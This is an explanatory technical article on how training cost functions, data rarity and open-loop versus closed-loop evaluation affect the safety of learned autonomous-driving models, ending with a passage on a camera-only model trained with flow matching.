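# How the training cost function shapes the safety of learned driving models and their behaviour in unseen scenes

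## What a driving model's cost function measures

A learned driving model is a neural network that turns camera images, or a description of the surrounding scene, into a planned path or into commands for steering, acceleration and braking. An early example, Dean Pomerleau's ALVINN, predicted a steering angle from camera and radar images and followed lanes on public roads. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues, 2020) contrasts such models with the modular systems that industry mostly built at the time, in which separate programs detect objects, locate the car, plan and steer. The planner is the part of a driving system that chooses the path and speed. A neural network planner that receives lanes and road users instead of images is also a driving model. End-to-end and modular designs have since become more similar. Many current models keep maps and lists of objects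 inside them, but *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) still classes them as end-to-end because training shapes those parts around the final driving task.

Training adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers inside it, to reduce a single number called the cost. The rule for calculating the cost is the cost function, also called the loss or the objective. A mistake affects training only through its effect on the cost.

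### Imitation and reinforcement

Developers train driving models in two main ways. In imitation learning, people drive a car that records what its sensors pick up and what the driver does, and training adjusts the network until its output resembles the driver's. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, write the cost as an average over $N$ recorded samples:

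$$\hat{R}(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L\big(y_i,\ \pi_\theta(o_i)\big)$$

Here $o_i$ is one observation, such as a set of camera images, and $y_i$ is what the human driver did next. The output of a network with parameters $\theta$ is $\pi_\theta(o_i)$, and $L$ is the penalty for the difference between that output and the driver's action. When the output is a path, $y_i$ lists the positions the driver reached over the next few seconds, and $L$ grows with the displacement error, which is the distance between those positions and the planned ones. Models built on language models often output the path as a string of tokens, and $L$ then penalises giving a low probability to the tokens that represent the driver's path.

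In reinforcement learning no recording supplies the answer. The model acts, usually in simulation, and a program scores the outcome with a reward, a number that training makes large. The goal is the highest expected total over drives $\tau$:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim p_\theta}\big[R(\tau)\big], \qquad R(\tau) = \sum_t \gamma^t r_t$$

The reward at time step $t$ is $r_t$. The discount factor $\gamma$ is at or just below 1, and values below 1 make later rewards count for less. A designer might reward speed towards the goal and penalise crashes or driving on the pavement; Tampuu and colleagues found all three in use. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) points out that a reward is a cost multiplied by −1, so most points about designing one also apply to the other.

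The larger difference between the two methods is where the samples come from. Imitation uses recordings made before training starts. In reinforcement learning, the model produces the samples by driving, so they change as the model changes. Much current work uses both methods in turn. Yang and colleagues, for example, describe a first stage of imitation followed by post-training, which trains the resulting model further, often with a different cost function.

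### What gradient descent works with

What a developer would like to make small is the expected cost, the average over every situation that the car could meet, with each situation counted as often as it occurs:

$$R(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(o,y) \sim P}\big[L(y,\ \pi_\theta(o))\big]$$

Nobody knows $P$, the distribution of situations and human responses on real roads. Training therefore minimises $\hat{R}$, the average cost over the recordings, as an estimate of $R$. *Introduction to stochastic gradient methods* (Weissmann, 2026) uses the standard names, expected risk for $R$ and empirical risk for $\hat{R}$. "Risk" here means average cost, not danger. Reinforcement learning similarly estimates $J$ by the mean reward over a sample of drives.

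The procedure that lowers the average is gradient descent. The gradient $\nabla\hat{R}$ lists, for every parameter, how fast the average cost would rise if that parameter rose slightly. Each step moves all the parameters a little way in the opposite direction:

$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - \alpha\,\nabla\hat{R}(\theta_k)$$

The step size $\alpha$ is the learning rate, and if it is small enough, the step lowers the cost. Computing the gradient over millions of frames for every step would take too long, so developers usually estimate it from a small random batch of frames.

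With squared error, each frame's contribution to the gradient is proportional to its error. Other things equal, a frame on which the plan is 5 m off contributes 25 times as much as one on which it is 0.20 m off. But the contributions are averaged over all frames, and a frame that shows a child in the road gets no more weight in that average than a frame of empty motorway.

### Ten frames in a million

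Suppose a training set holds a million frames, ten of which show a pedestrian stepping out in front of the car. Model A errs by 0.20 m on every frame. Model B errs by 0.19 m on the ordinary frames and by 5 m on the ten with the pedestrian, for example because it plans to stop 5 m too late.

| | Error on 999,990 ordinary frames | Error on 10 pedestrian frames | Mean squared error (m²) | Mean squared error if the ten frames count 16 times (m²) |
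|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.20 m | 0.20 m | 0.0400 | 0.0400 |
| Model B | 0.19 m | 5 m | 0.0363 | 0.0401 |

Training on mean squared error selects B. The pedestrian frames make up less than 1% of B's total cost, and a gain of one centimetre everywhere else outweighs them. To find the weight $w$ at which A wins, set B's advantage on the ordinary frames against its disadvantage on the ten:

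$$999{,}990 \times (0.20^2 - 0.19^2) \;<\; 10\,w \times (5^2 - 0.20^2)$$

The left side is about 3,900 and the right side is $249.6\,w$, so $w$ must exceed 15.6. Squaring keeps this weight relatively low because it magnifies large errors. With mean absolute error, which many driving models use, the ten frames would need a weight of about 208.

More recording of the same kind would not help, because ten million frames from the same roads would hold about a hundred pedestrian frames, and both averages would not change. Tampuu and colleagues describe this trade-off in real imitation learning, where a model can become less accurate on rare, hard cases in order to copy common, easy ones more precisely. They cite an experiment in which training on more data made a model perform worse in situations that its training data did not contain.

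Training in batches adds a further difficulty, which Liu and Feng (2024) analyse in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*. In the invented example, a random batch of 256 frames contains one of the ten pedestrian frames only about once in 390 batches. The other batches contain no information about pedestrians. Liu and Feng compare the usual gradient estimate with one that uses only the safety-critical samples. If those samples make up a fraction $10^{-r}$ of the data, the usual estimate has a variance at least $10^r$ times as large. With ten frames in a million, $r$ is 5 and the factor is 100,000. The result assumes that the ordinary samples do not shift the parameters on average, and that the size of a sample's gradient does not depend on whether the sample is critical. Liu and Feng acknowledge that neither assumption holds exactly. In the invented example, the ordinary frames do shift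 the parameters towards B, which makes the problem worse than it would be under the theorem's assumptions.

A team that knew which ten frames mattered could apply the factor of 16 at once, but finding those frames is hard. Liu and Feng note that the definition of a critical event depends on the task, and that in perception for self-driving cars common cases often outnumber critical ones by more than a million to one, while the usual rebalancing methods handle ratios below about a thousand. Some developers rebalance by steering angle and speed, which would give the pedestrian frames more weight only if the driver's response happened to fall in a range with few examples. Weighting frames by the model's error would find B's 5 m mistakes, but also every frame with a faulty label. *Closing the gap towards end-to-end autonomous vehicle system* (2019) takes this approach further, with a tail-weighted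 cost that trains only on the largest errors.

### Three reasons for unsafe driving at a low cost

Varshney and Alemzadeh argue in *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (2016) that minimising average loss is not always enough when people could be harmed. Their objections and the example above give three reasons why a model with a low cost may drive dangerously: the cost measures the wrong thing, it gives harms the wrong weights, or the training data don't include the situation the car is in.

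In the pedestrian example, the error in metres tracked the danger, but often it does not. A plan that strays 1 m towards an empty hard shoulder has the same squared error as one that strays 1 m towards an oncoming lorry. Varshney and Alemzadeh observe that the usual losses are abstract distances between a prediction and a recorded value, with no term for injury or death. Yang and colleagues give a milder case, in which two paths can lie equally far from the human driver's even though one is smooth and the other brakes and accelerates hard. As Guan and colleagues stress, the recorded path is also only what one driver happened to do, so a displacement cost penalises other paths that would have been just as safe. Rewards have a similar weakness. Knox and colleagues note that an outcome has no effect on the reward if the designer leaves it out. For example, a reward made up only of progress and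 collisions would be the same whether or not the car ran a red light, as long as it hit nothing.

A cost function can also include every relevant harm but weight the harms wrongly against each other. Model B's cost function counted the 5 m errors but gave them less weight than a centimetre of error elsewhere. Varshney and Alemzadeh add that the theory behind averages relies on large numbers of cases, whereas a system in use meets a finite number, so its actual cost over a short run may be far above the expected value. A good average elsewhere does not protect a person who steps into the road, whose safety depends on the model's decision at that moment.

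Without the ten pedestrian frames in the invented data set, model B's mean squared error falls to 0.0361, and no weight can restore A's lead because there are no pedestrian errors left to multiply. How the model responds when a pedestrian steps out then depends on the built-in tendencies of the chosen type of network, which Varshney and Alemzadeh call inductive bias. It also depends partly on chance. Tampuu and colleagues report that the same driving network, trained on the same data from different starting values or with the frames in a different order, can learn to drive in a qualitatively different way.

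A better optimiser does not remove these problems. If the cost measures the wrong thing, even a perfect optimiser, which always finds the parameters with the lowest possible average cost, finds the model that is best at the wrong thing. Knox and colleagues remark that an optimiser is only as good as the metric it works on. If the weights are wrong, a perfect optimiser picks B over A every time, where a less thorough one might have stopped at A. If the data lack the situation, A and B may tie on everything the optimiser can compare. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) sorts accidents along similar lines. It argues that a wrong objective does harm even with perfect learning and infinite data, while a correct objective can still fail through too little data or through inputs unlike those in training.

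When a network's size or the information in the camera images prevents it from fitting every frame well, the weights decide how it trades off errors between frames. A network flexible enough to err by 0.19 m on every frame, pedestrians included, would beat both A and B, and a perfect optimiser would find it, so the weights would then hardly matter on the recorded frames. A good fit to ten frames is also weak evidence of how the network will handle a pedestrian in an eleventh. A low cost is still useful when the loss reflects harm. Varshney and Alemzadeh count it as a strength of the method that minimising such a loss automatically reduces the probability of harm.

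### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

A training cost is calculated on the training data, so developers test the finished model separately. In an open-loop test, the model proposes a path for each recorded scene, and the test scores that path against the recording. The next input comes from the recording, whatever path the model proposed. In a closed-loop test, the model drives on a road or in a simulator, and each action changes what it sees next.

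In an open-loop test, the other vehicles' movements and the model's view both come from a recording. In a typical closed-loop simulation, a program steers the other vehicles and the simulator generates the view. *DriveE2E* (2025) presents a benchmark between the two, in which the simulator generates the model's view but the other vehicles repeat their recorded movements and do not react to the car. Guan and colleagues explain that replaying recordings cannot show whether a model recovers from its own deviations or copes with the reactions of others. They add that closed-loop simulation can show this, but cannot by itself show that the result carries over to real roads.

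### Three kinds of unseen situation

Good results on the training data may fail to carry over because of distribution shift, which *AI Alignment* (2023), a general survey of the field, defines as a difference between the training distribution and the one a system encounters in testing or use. In the notation above, training estimates the expected cost under $P$, but the car then drives under some other distribution $Q$, where the cost can be high even if it is low under $P$. A driving model can encounter three kinds of unseen situation, only two of which involve a shift.

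New samples of familiar scenes come from the same distribution as the training data: another dry afternoon on the same type of road. Here statistical theory offers guarantees. Suppose that a test records, for each of $n$ fresh frames, whether the plan was more than 1 m off. For a fixed model and independent frames, *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* (2016) gives a bound on the gap between the true error rate $R$ and the measured rate $R_n$, which holds with probability at least $1-\eta$:

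$$|R - R_n| \le \sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\log\frac{2}{\eta}}$$

With a million frames, there is a 95% probability that the gap is at most 0.14 percentage points. Model B's rate of such errors is 0.001%, less than a hundredth of that margin. Tighter bounds exist for rare errors, but they require a test set that contains some of those errors. A test set of 100,000 independent frames would have a 37% chance of containing no pedestrian frames. Real frames are also not independent, since ten consecutive frames may show one second of the same encounter.

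A model can also reach unfamiliar states through its own errors, even on a familiar road. If a human driver always keeps near the centre of the lane, the recordings do not show how to return from its edge. A model that drifts there has caused a distribution shift through its own driving, and its next error may be larger. Held-out recordings cannot reveal this problem, because they too contain only positions that human drivers steered into. Reinforcement learning is less exposed to it, as Tampuu and colleagues note, because the model trains on the states that its own actions lead to. If that training takes place in simulation, however, the difference between the simulator and the road is another distribution shift.

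Even a model that has made no earlier driving errors can meet unfamiliar scenes, such as roadworks with an odd layout, the aftermath of an accident, or a combination of town and weather that no recording covers. Tampuu and colleagues cite models that failed after only a change of light. They also describe a ball rolling into the road. On a residential street, a car should slow down because a child may follow, while on a motorway, sudden braking may be more dangerous than hitting the ball. If a model's recordings contain balls only on motorways, it could fit every recording perfectly and still learn the wrong response for the street.

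## Low error against recorded driving and what it says about driving

Open-loop tests take few resources and are easy to repeat, so researchers have long compared driving models by their error on recordings held out of training. The comparison is useful only if models with a lower error also drive better. Checking this requires testing the same models both open-loop and closed-loop.

### Forty-five models in one simulator

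*On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2018) ran this check in CARLA, an urban driving simulator with two towns and adjustable weather. The study trained 45 networks to imitate an automatic driver that had access to the exact map and the position of every vehicle and pedestrian. Each network received a camera image, the car's speed and a navigation command such as "left", and output only a steering angle. The automatic driver's rules controlled the throttle and brake. The models differed in the amount of training data (from 12 minutes to 80 hours), the number of layers, the loss and the safeguards against overfitting. Some also trained on images from side cameras, and some on recoveries from deliberate steering disturbances.

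At eleven points during training, the team measured each model's steering error on recordings and had it attempt 25 trips through traffic. The main results come from the second town, in weather absent from the training data. The table shows how strongly each error measure correlates with the share of trips completed, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

| Measure of steering error | Recordings | Correlation with trips completed |
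|---|---|---|
| Squared error | Front camera | 0.39 |
| Absolute error | Front camera | 0.61 |
| Share of frames where the error exceeds a set fraction of the expert's angle | Front camera | 0.64 |
| Share of frames with the wrong choice of left, straight or right | Front camera | 0.65 |
| Squared error | Front camera, with steering disturbances | 0.54 |
| Squared error | Front and side cameras | 0.77 |

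Squared error on ordinary front-camera recordings had the weakest correlation with driving success, at 0.39, which accounts for about 15% of the variance. The team had expected weighting errors by speed to help. They had also expected summing errors over consecutive frames to help, since a small bias held in one direction takes a car off the road while random jitter mostly cancels out. Neither did better than plain absolute error.

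Changing the recordings helped more than changing the formula. The side cameras pointed 30 degrees to the left and right, so their images resemble what the car would see after turning off course. The correct response to these images is to steer back, so error on them measures the model's ability to recover.

These correlations probably understate how useful the error is for ruling out very poor models. Codevilla and colleagues calculated them on only the half of the models with the lowest error, and narrowing the range of a variable usually weakens its correlations. Measures of driving also differ from one another; the share of the route covered correlated at only 0.44 with the distance driven between infractions.

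Among models good enough to be candidates, though, squared error was a poor guide to driving performance. Three of them had a mean squared error of 0.0065 or 0.0066 in the second town, but they completed 1, 9 and 14 of their 25 trips. In another pair with similar errors, the model trained on squared error with only a front camera crashed in every trial, typically because it turned at the wrong moment or in the wrong direction. The other, trained on absolute error with three cameras, completed most trials. Both often deviated from the expert's steering. The visible difference was that the first model made a large error in a turn, which was too brief to change its average much.

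To see how this would affect a developer, the team took six design choices in each of the two towns and checked whether the variant with the lowest error also drove best. The variant with the lowest squared error drove best in 6 of the 12 cases, while picking at random would have found the best driver in nearly 5. With the measure based on relative error, the lowest-error variant drove best in 10.

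On real dashboard-camera recordings, three existing networks that chose between accelerating, braking, left and right were correct on 78.0%, 81.8% and 83.3% of frames. All three scored about 90% on straight driving. In turns their scores ranged from 32.4% to 50.7%, a gap that is hard to see from overall accuracy.

### Planning without cameras

The same weakness later affected research on end-to-end driving models, which researchers usually compared on nuScenes, a public dataset of about 1,000 short scenes from Boston and Singapore. They ranked planners by displacement error over the next three seconds and by the share of plans that would hit another road user at its recorded position. Two prominent entries were UniAD, which detects and tracks road users and predicts their movement before planning, and VAD, which represents the scene as lines and vectors.

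*Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* (Zhai, Feng and colleagues, 2023) tested a small network that used no cameras or lidar. Its 21 inputs were the car's last four positions and headings, its velocity and acceleration, and a command to go left, right or straight. Its average displacement error was 0.29 m, compared with 0.37 m for the larger version of VAD and 1.03 m for UniAD. Its collision rate was 0.19%, compared with 0.14% for VAD, a difference of only two or three samples out of 4,819.

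With past positions alone, the network's error was 0.97 m. Adding acceleration reduced it to 0.49 m, then adding velocity reduced it to 0.35 m and adding the command to 0.29 m. Part of the last improvement comes from information about the future because, following common practice on nuScenes, the command is "left" or "right" when the recorded car goes on to move more than 2 m sideways within three seconds. Zhai and colleagues built the network to make a point about the test, and they call it an impractical toy that could not drive in the real world.

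In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment more strictly. They removed the past positions, because a human driver had produced them, and ran the other models with and without data on the car's own motion in any part of the network. They also added a measure of how often a plan crosses the edge of the road.

| Planner | Cameras | Own motion | Average displacement error | Hits a road user | Crosses road edge |
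|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight on at current speed | No | Yes | 0.83 m | 1.08% | 8.62% |
| Small network | No | Yes | 0.35 m | 0.37% | 2.93% |
| UniAD | Yes | No | 1.03 m | 0.77% | 1.93% |
| UniAD | Yes | Yes | 0.46 m | 0.37% | 1.59% |
| VAD | Yes | No | 1.25 m | 1.09% | 3.82% |
| VAD | Yes | Yes | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% |

A rule that keeps the car at its current speed has a lower displacement error than either camera model does without motion data. With motion data, the camera models have about the same error as a network with no visual input.

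Li and colleagues then tested which inputs VAD relied on. When they replaced every camera image with a blank one, object detection failed completely, but the displacement error rose only from 0.37 m to 0.46 m. Halving the speed given to the model, with the images intact, raised the error to 3.19 m. When given a speed of zero, the model planned to stay almost still, which suggests how a model that copies the car's current speed could fail to move off after a stop. The near-stationary plans also halved the rate of crossing the road edge, so the new measure can also miss poor driving.

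### Why extrapolation scores well

About 74% of nuScenes is straight driving, by Li and colleagues' count. On such roads physics does most of the predicting. If a car's acceleration changes by $\Delta a$ just after the prediction, a plan that assumes no change is wrong after $t$ seconds by

$$e(t) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta a\,t^2$$

A gentle change in speed of 0.5 m/s² moves a car 6 cm from its constant-speed position after half a second and 25 cm after a full second. A model that has to estimate its speed from images and is wrong by 0.5 m/s will be 50 cm out after one second. This probably explains much of why UniAD's error more than halved once it received the speed directly.

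The way researchers average the error further favours extrapolation. The published figure is the mean of three average errors, taken over the first one, two and three seconds. Positions are half a second apart, so the two in the first second carry 61% of the weight and the two in the last second carry 11%. Yet the need to brake or turn shows up mostly in the later positions.

Suppose a car is travelling at 10 m/s and, in one frame out of a hundred, the recorded driver brakes at 3 m/s² for an obstacle. A model that misses the obstacle and plans to continue at the same speed will be 13.5 m ahead of the recorded position after three seconds. The nuScenes formula gives that frame an error of about 3.1 m, which adds 0.03 m to the average over the hundred frames. In Zhai and colleagues' comparison, the blind network's average error was 0.08 m lower than VAD's, so it could have missed two such obstacles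 in every hundred frames and still had the lower error.

Perception does help on more complex roads. Li and colleagues added a map-recognition task to the training of their own camera model, which had no motion data. On frames with a turning command, the rate of collisions with road users fell from 2.25% to 0.78%, while the displacement error rose slightly, from 0.81 m to 0.89 m. On straight frames, both figures got worse. Since turns make up only about 13% of the test set, the map task made the overall averages worse, though it reduced the share of plans crossing the road edge.

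Scoring plans by collisions instead of distance from the recorded path does not solve the problem on its own. UniAD has an optional final step that bends the planned path away from other road users. This step cut collisions from 0.62% to 0.51%, but it raised the share of plans that crossed the road edge from 1.72% to 7.83% because it did not account for the edge. The collision count is also coarse. Zhai and colleagues found that the half-metre grid then in use registered about 2% of the human drivers' paths as collisions, although none of the drivers had hit anything.

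### Rankings that reverse on nuPlan

In the nuScenes tests, the model never controlled the car. nuPlan, a simulator built from 1,300 hours of recorded traffic, can run each scene as an open-loop test, like those on nuScenes, or as a closed-loop test, in which the planner controls the simulated car. Planners receive an accurate map and object list instead of images. The open-loop score measures how closely an eight-second plan matches the human driver's path. The closed-loop score combines progress, time to collision, compliance with speed limits and comfort, and usually drops to zero after a collision that is the planner's fault. Both scores run from 0 to 100.

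In *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (2023), Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues ran several planners on 1,118 scenes. The closed-loop scores below come from simulations in which the other vehicles react.

| Planner | How it plans | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Open | Small network given the lane's centre line and the car's own motion | 86 | 54 |
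| GC-PGP | Learned, from a graph of lanes | 83 | 55 |
| Urban Driver | Learned, from map outlines | 82 | 50 |
| PlanCNN | Learned, from a picture of the scene seen from above | 64 | 72 |
| PDM-Closed | Rules, with simulated trials of 15 candidate plans | 42 | 92 |
| IDM | Rules for following a lane and the car ahead | 38 | 77 |

The open-loop and closed-loop rankings are nearly opposite, with a rank correlation of −0.77. In one scene, IDM chose a different lane from the human driver but stayed safely on the road, so it scored badly in the open-loop test and well in the closed-loop test. PDM-Open predicted the human's lane correctly, but once it was driving, small errors fed into its next predictions and it eventually left the road.

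Part of this contrast comes from the choice of planners. The two rule-based planners were not trained to match human paths, so their low open-loop scores are expected. PDM-Closed also picks its plan with a scoring function that closely resembles the benchmark's, and the simulated traffic follows IDM's rules, which Dauner and colleagues describe as unrealistically passive. Even among the four learned planners, however, PlanCNN drives best and has the lowest open-loop score. It is also the only one of the four that does not receive the car's own motion as input, which Dauner and colleagues suggest as a possible reason for its better driving.

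Their experiments on single planners are stronger evidence that a planner can score better against recorded driving without driving better. When they cut IDM's maximum acceleration to a tenth, its open-loop score rose from 38 to 48 while its closed-loop score fell from 77 to 54. They also built a hybrid in which a network corrects PDM-Closed's plan, but only the positions more than two seconds ahead. The simulator's controller uses just the first two seconds of a plan, so the car drives exactly as before, yet the open-loop score doubles from 42 to 84. Letting the network correct the whole plan raises the open-loop score by another three points but lowers the closed-loop score from 92 to 58.

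The controller also matters because it must turn the network's output, a series of positions, into steering and braking. This can be hard even when the positions lie close to the human path. *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (2026) identifies this as a neglected cause of the gap between results on recorded driving and results in closed-loop tests. Its method refines the plans to make them physically plausible, which helped it win a closed-loop driving challenge.

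### Waymo's scaling study

The best evidence in favour of open-loop error comes from the robotaxi company Waymo. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained 84 models with 0.9 million to 118 million parameters, using a dataset of 447,000 hours of human driving. From five seconds of history, each model predicts the next eleven seconds of movement for eight road users as strings of tokens. The cost function is cross-entropy, which penalises a model for giving the recorded tokens a low probability. The models share this cost function and a basic design, but differ in size and amount of training.

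For each of seven computing budgets, the team estimated the best balance between model size and data. The cost of the best model then fell with the amount of computation $C$ according to

$$L(C) = a\,C^{\,b} + L_\infty$$

where $b$ is negative and $L_\infty$ is a floor that more computation does not lower. Displacement error fell too. For the closed-loop test, the team briefly trained the models further to plan for the car alone along a given route, and ran them in 30-second simulations among a mixture of replayed and reactive road users. The number of failed scenarios also fell as computation grew, along a similar curve. Baniodeh and colleagues conclude that open-loop performance can be a good proxy for closed-loop performance, although they caution that their budgets span too narrow a range to establish a law.

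Their definition of failure makes agreement between the two tests more likely. A model fails a scenario if it causes a collision or travels significantly further or less far than the human driver did. The two distance conditions measure resemblance to the human, as the training cost does, and the published curve adds all three kinds of failure together. Some of the improvement could therefore come from matching the human's progress more closely instead of from fewer collisions. The team also adjusted each model's preference for progress until all were about equally assertive. This makes the comparison of skill fair, but it removes a difference in driving style that could have weakened the link between the two tests.

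A smaller academic experiment partly answers the objection about resemblance. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports on imitation models trained on increasing numbers of scenes and tested in simulation on new ones. With more training scenes, the models collided and left the road less often and made more progress towards the goal, though the gains levelled off after about 20,000 scenes. An earlier study of camera-based models, *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2024), also reports that displacement error fell as a power law in the amount of data. It includes closed-loop scores, but its open-loop and closed-loop settings differ too much for a fair comparison.

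### What the developer changed

Baniodeh and colleagues explain the conflict with earlier work by noting that those studies compared models that differed in design, size and objective at once. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, similarly interpret the Waymo result as a relationship that holds within one family of models but not across families.

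Codevilla and colleagues' 45 models were also variants of one network trained to do one task, yet squared error predicted their driving poorly. Their detailed results suggest that what the developer changed to reduce the error matters more than whether the models belong to one family. When they increased the training data from 12 minutes to 25 hours, squared error in the first town fell from 0.0086 to 0.0007 and the share of trips completed rose from 44% to 76%. A model trained on five hours of data had a slightly lower error than the 25-hour model but completed only 60% of trips, so the trend was not perfect, though it broadly agrees with Waymo's result.

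When the kind of training data changed, however, the model with the lower error completed fewer trips. In the second town, a model trained without steering disturbances had a squared error of 0.0066 and completed 4% of its trips, while one trained with them had a squared error of 0.0077 and completed 20%. The same happened in the first town when the cost function changed. A model trained on squared error had a squared error of 0.0010 and completed 84% of its trips, while one trained on absolute error had a squared error of 0.0012 and completed 96%. Using one of two cost functions to compare models trained on each favours the model trained on that function.

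A lower error seems to be a fair sign of better driving when a developer adds data and computation but keeps the inputs, the cost function and the type of data fixed. The extra data and computation presumably improve predictions in many situations, including some of the difficult ones. A new input can lower the error by improving predictions in a much narrower range of situations, as the car's own speed did on nuScenes.

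The limited evidence from planners of different designs does not show that lower displacement error goes with better driving. Wang and colleagues compared the published displacement errors of seven planners with their closed-loop scores in CARLA. UniAD had the lowest error, 0.73 m, but the second-worst driving score, while the best driver had an error of 0.92 m. They report a rank correlation of −0.36, which is indistinguishable from zero with only seven planners, and the seven pairs in their table give −0.14. Without one old planner that had both the highest error and the lowest driving score, the correlation is +0.37, which would mean that planners with larger errors tended to drive better. The same team found that closed-loop scores were much more closely matched by PDMS, an open-loop score based on collisions, road departure and progress instead of distance to the human path.

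Displacement error is somewhat more informative when the test scenes are harder. *DriveE2E* compares five models on more varied driving than nuScenes offers. Zhai and colleagues' blind network had both the largest displacement error and the worst closed-loop driving. Among the camera models, however, VAD was ahead in the open-loop test and UniAD was ahead in the closed-loop test. Yang and colleagues therefore treat open-loop scores as supporting evidence rather than a final measure of driving quality.

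Using more computation on a fixed model does not always improve its driving. In *Lao Siji*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) adapted a single production driver-assistance model and tested changes to its training one at a time in closed-loop simulation. Longer training, which normally lowers the training cost, did not measurably improve the car's driving.

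## Averaged paths and shortcuts in a camera-only model

On nuScenes, giving a network the car's own speed lowered its error but did not show that it could drive. Such an input also causes problems in training, because the network learns to rely on whatever lowers its cost function. *Learning to Drive in a Day* (KE:SAI, 2026) presents a training recipe designed to address this problem. KE:SAI describes itself in a press release (2026) as a non-profit open-science lab co-founded by the AI lab kyutai and the ELLIS Institute Tübingen. It released the recipe on 2 November 2026 as version 0.2 of py123d_garage ("garage" for short), with code, weights and a log of more than 50 experiments, including failed ones.

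The model has 68 million parameters. It receives the front camera's current image, its image from one second earlier, and the car's speed. It can also receive up to three points on the intended route, 40 m, 60 m and 80 m ahead. An encoder condenses the images into 64 tokens, short lists of numbers that represent the scene from above. A planner turns the tokens, the speed and any route points into a path. The design also accepts lidar, but KE:SAI left it out because some of the benchmarks don't provide it.

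The model is trained on about 1,800 hours of public recordings. About 1,650 hours are from the Physical AI AV dataset, 124 from the part of nuPlan that has camera images, and 7 from the training scenes of AlpaSim, a closed-loop simulator that reconstructs recorded scenes and renders the camera view from wherever the model has driven. The model learns only by imitating human drivers, and training takes less than a day on one machine with eight H100 chips. KE:SAI tests the same weights on six benchmarks. Earlier driving models with fully open data and code were either tested on a single benchmark or needed separately tuned weights for each.

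### Where squared error puts the path

Suppose that a road divides around a traffic island. In recordings that look alike to the network, 60% of drivers pass 2 m to the left of the middle and 40% pass 2 m to the right. If $x$ is the planned sideways position in metres, with left negative, the mean squared error is

$$C_2(x) = 0.6\,(x+2)^2 + 0.4\,(x-2)^2 = (x+0.4)^2 + 3.84$$

The cost is smallest at $x=-0.4$, 40 cm left of the middle, where the island stands and nobody drove. It is 3.84 m² there, compared with 6.4 m² for the left path and 9.6 m² for the right. Training on more recordings of the same junction would locate this minimum more precisely, but the path would still hit the island.

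Mean absolute error behaves differently. Anywhere between the two paths it is

$$C_1(x) = 0.6\,(x+2) + 0.4\,(2-x) = 2 + 0.2\,x$$

With a 60–40 split in favour of the left path, the average absolute error is smallest at that path, where it equals 1.6 m. The median of the recorded positions minimises absolute error, while the mean minimises squared error. If the drivers split evenly, the average absolute error is 2 m at every point from one path to the other, so minimising it does not steer the network away from the island. Near an even split, a small change in the scene can also move the best position by 4 m. With the 60–40 split, the plan goes left even when the passenger's destination is on the right.

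Averaging sometimes helps by accident. In *Hidden Biases of End to End Driving Models*, Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger (2023) found that nearly all the leading models in the CARLA simulator relied on it to slow down. If half the drivers in similar scenes continue at 10 m/s and the other half wait, the averaged plan moves at 5 m/s, which may be the wrong speed in either case. They considered this averaging critical to the progress reported on CARLA, so a developer who removes it has to give the model a better way to slow down. Their own model, which replaced averaging and another bias with more principled methods, scored 11 points above the best previous work.

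### How flow matching commits to a path

KE:SAI replaced the direct comparison between the planned and recorded paths with a diffusion loss, in a form called flow matching. The planner learns to turn random noise into a path in small steps. For each training example, the procedure is:

1. Take the recorded path $y$ and draw random noise $z$ of the same size.
2. Pick a random number $s$ between 0 and 1, and mix the two as $x_s = (1-s)\,z + s\,y$.
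3. Give the network the mixture, the value of $s$ and the scene $o$, and have it predict the direction from the noise to the recorded path, $y-z$.
4. Penalise the squared error of that prediction:

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert v_\theta(x_s, s, o) - (y - z)\big\rVert^2$$

In use, the planner has no recorded path. It starts from fresh noise at $s=0$ and follows the predicted direction until $s=1$, and the point it reaches is the plan. *CAR-Flow*, which proposes a refinement of the method for generating images, notes that the network has to learn to transport noise to realistic outputs and, at the same time, to make those outputs fit the given conditions. In driving, the condition is the scene.

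The network still learns an average because the formula still contains a squared error, but it averages only over the recorded paths that could have produced the mixture it receives. This group narrows as $s$ grows. In the traffic island example, suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 1 m. At $s=0$ the mixture is pure noise and carries no information about the path, so the predicted direction leads to the old average, 0.4 m left of the middle. At $s=0.5$, a mixture half a metre to the left has about a 99% probability of having come from a left-hand path, and the predicted direction leads to a point 1.95 m to the left. A mixture half a metre to the right has a 97% probability of having come from a right-hand path, and the direction leads to a point 1.89 m to the right. Small differences in the starting noise can therefore determine which side the path takes. With a perfect network and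 small enough steps, 60% of starts end on the left path, 40% end on the right one, and practically none end on the island.

KE:SAI calls the resulting model "mode-seeking instead of mean-seeking". That is slightly too strong for the idealised example, because the planner takes the less common path 40% of the time. It doesn't select for safety either. If one driver in a hundred had clipped the island, a perfect copy of the distribution would produce that plan once in a hundred draws. The planner could also switch between paths, since two plans made from the same spot with fresh noise would take different paths 48% of the time. This risk should fade once the car has moved to one side, because drivers already on that side mostly stayed there.

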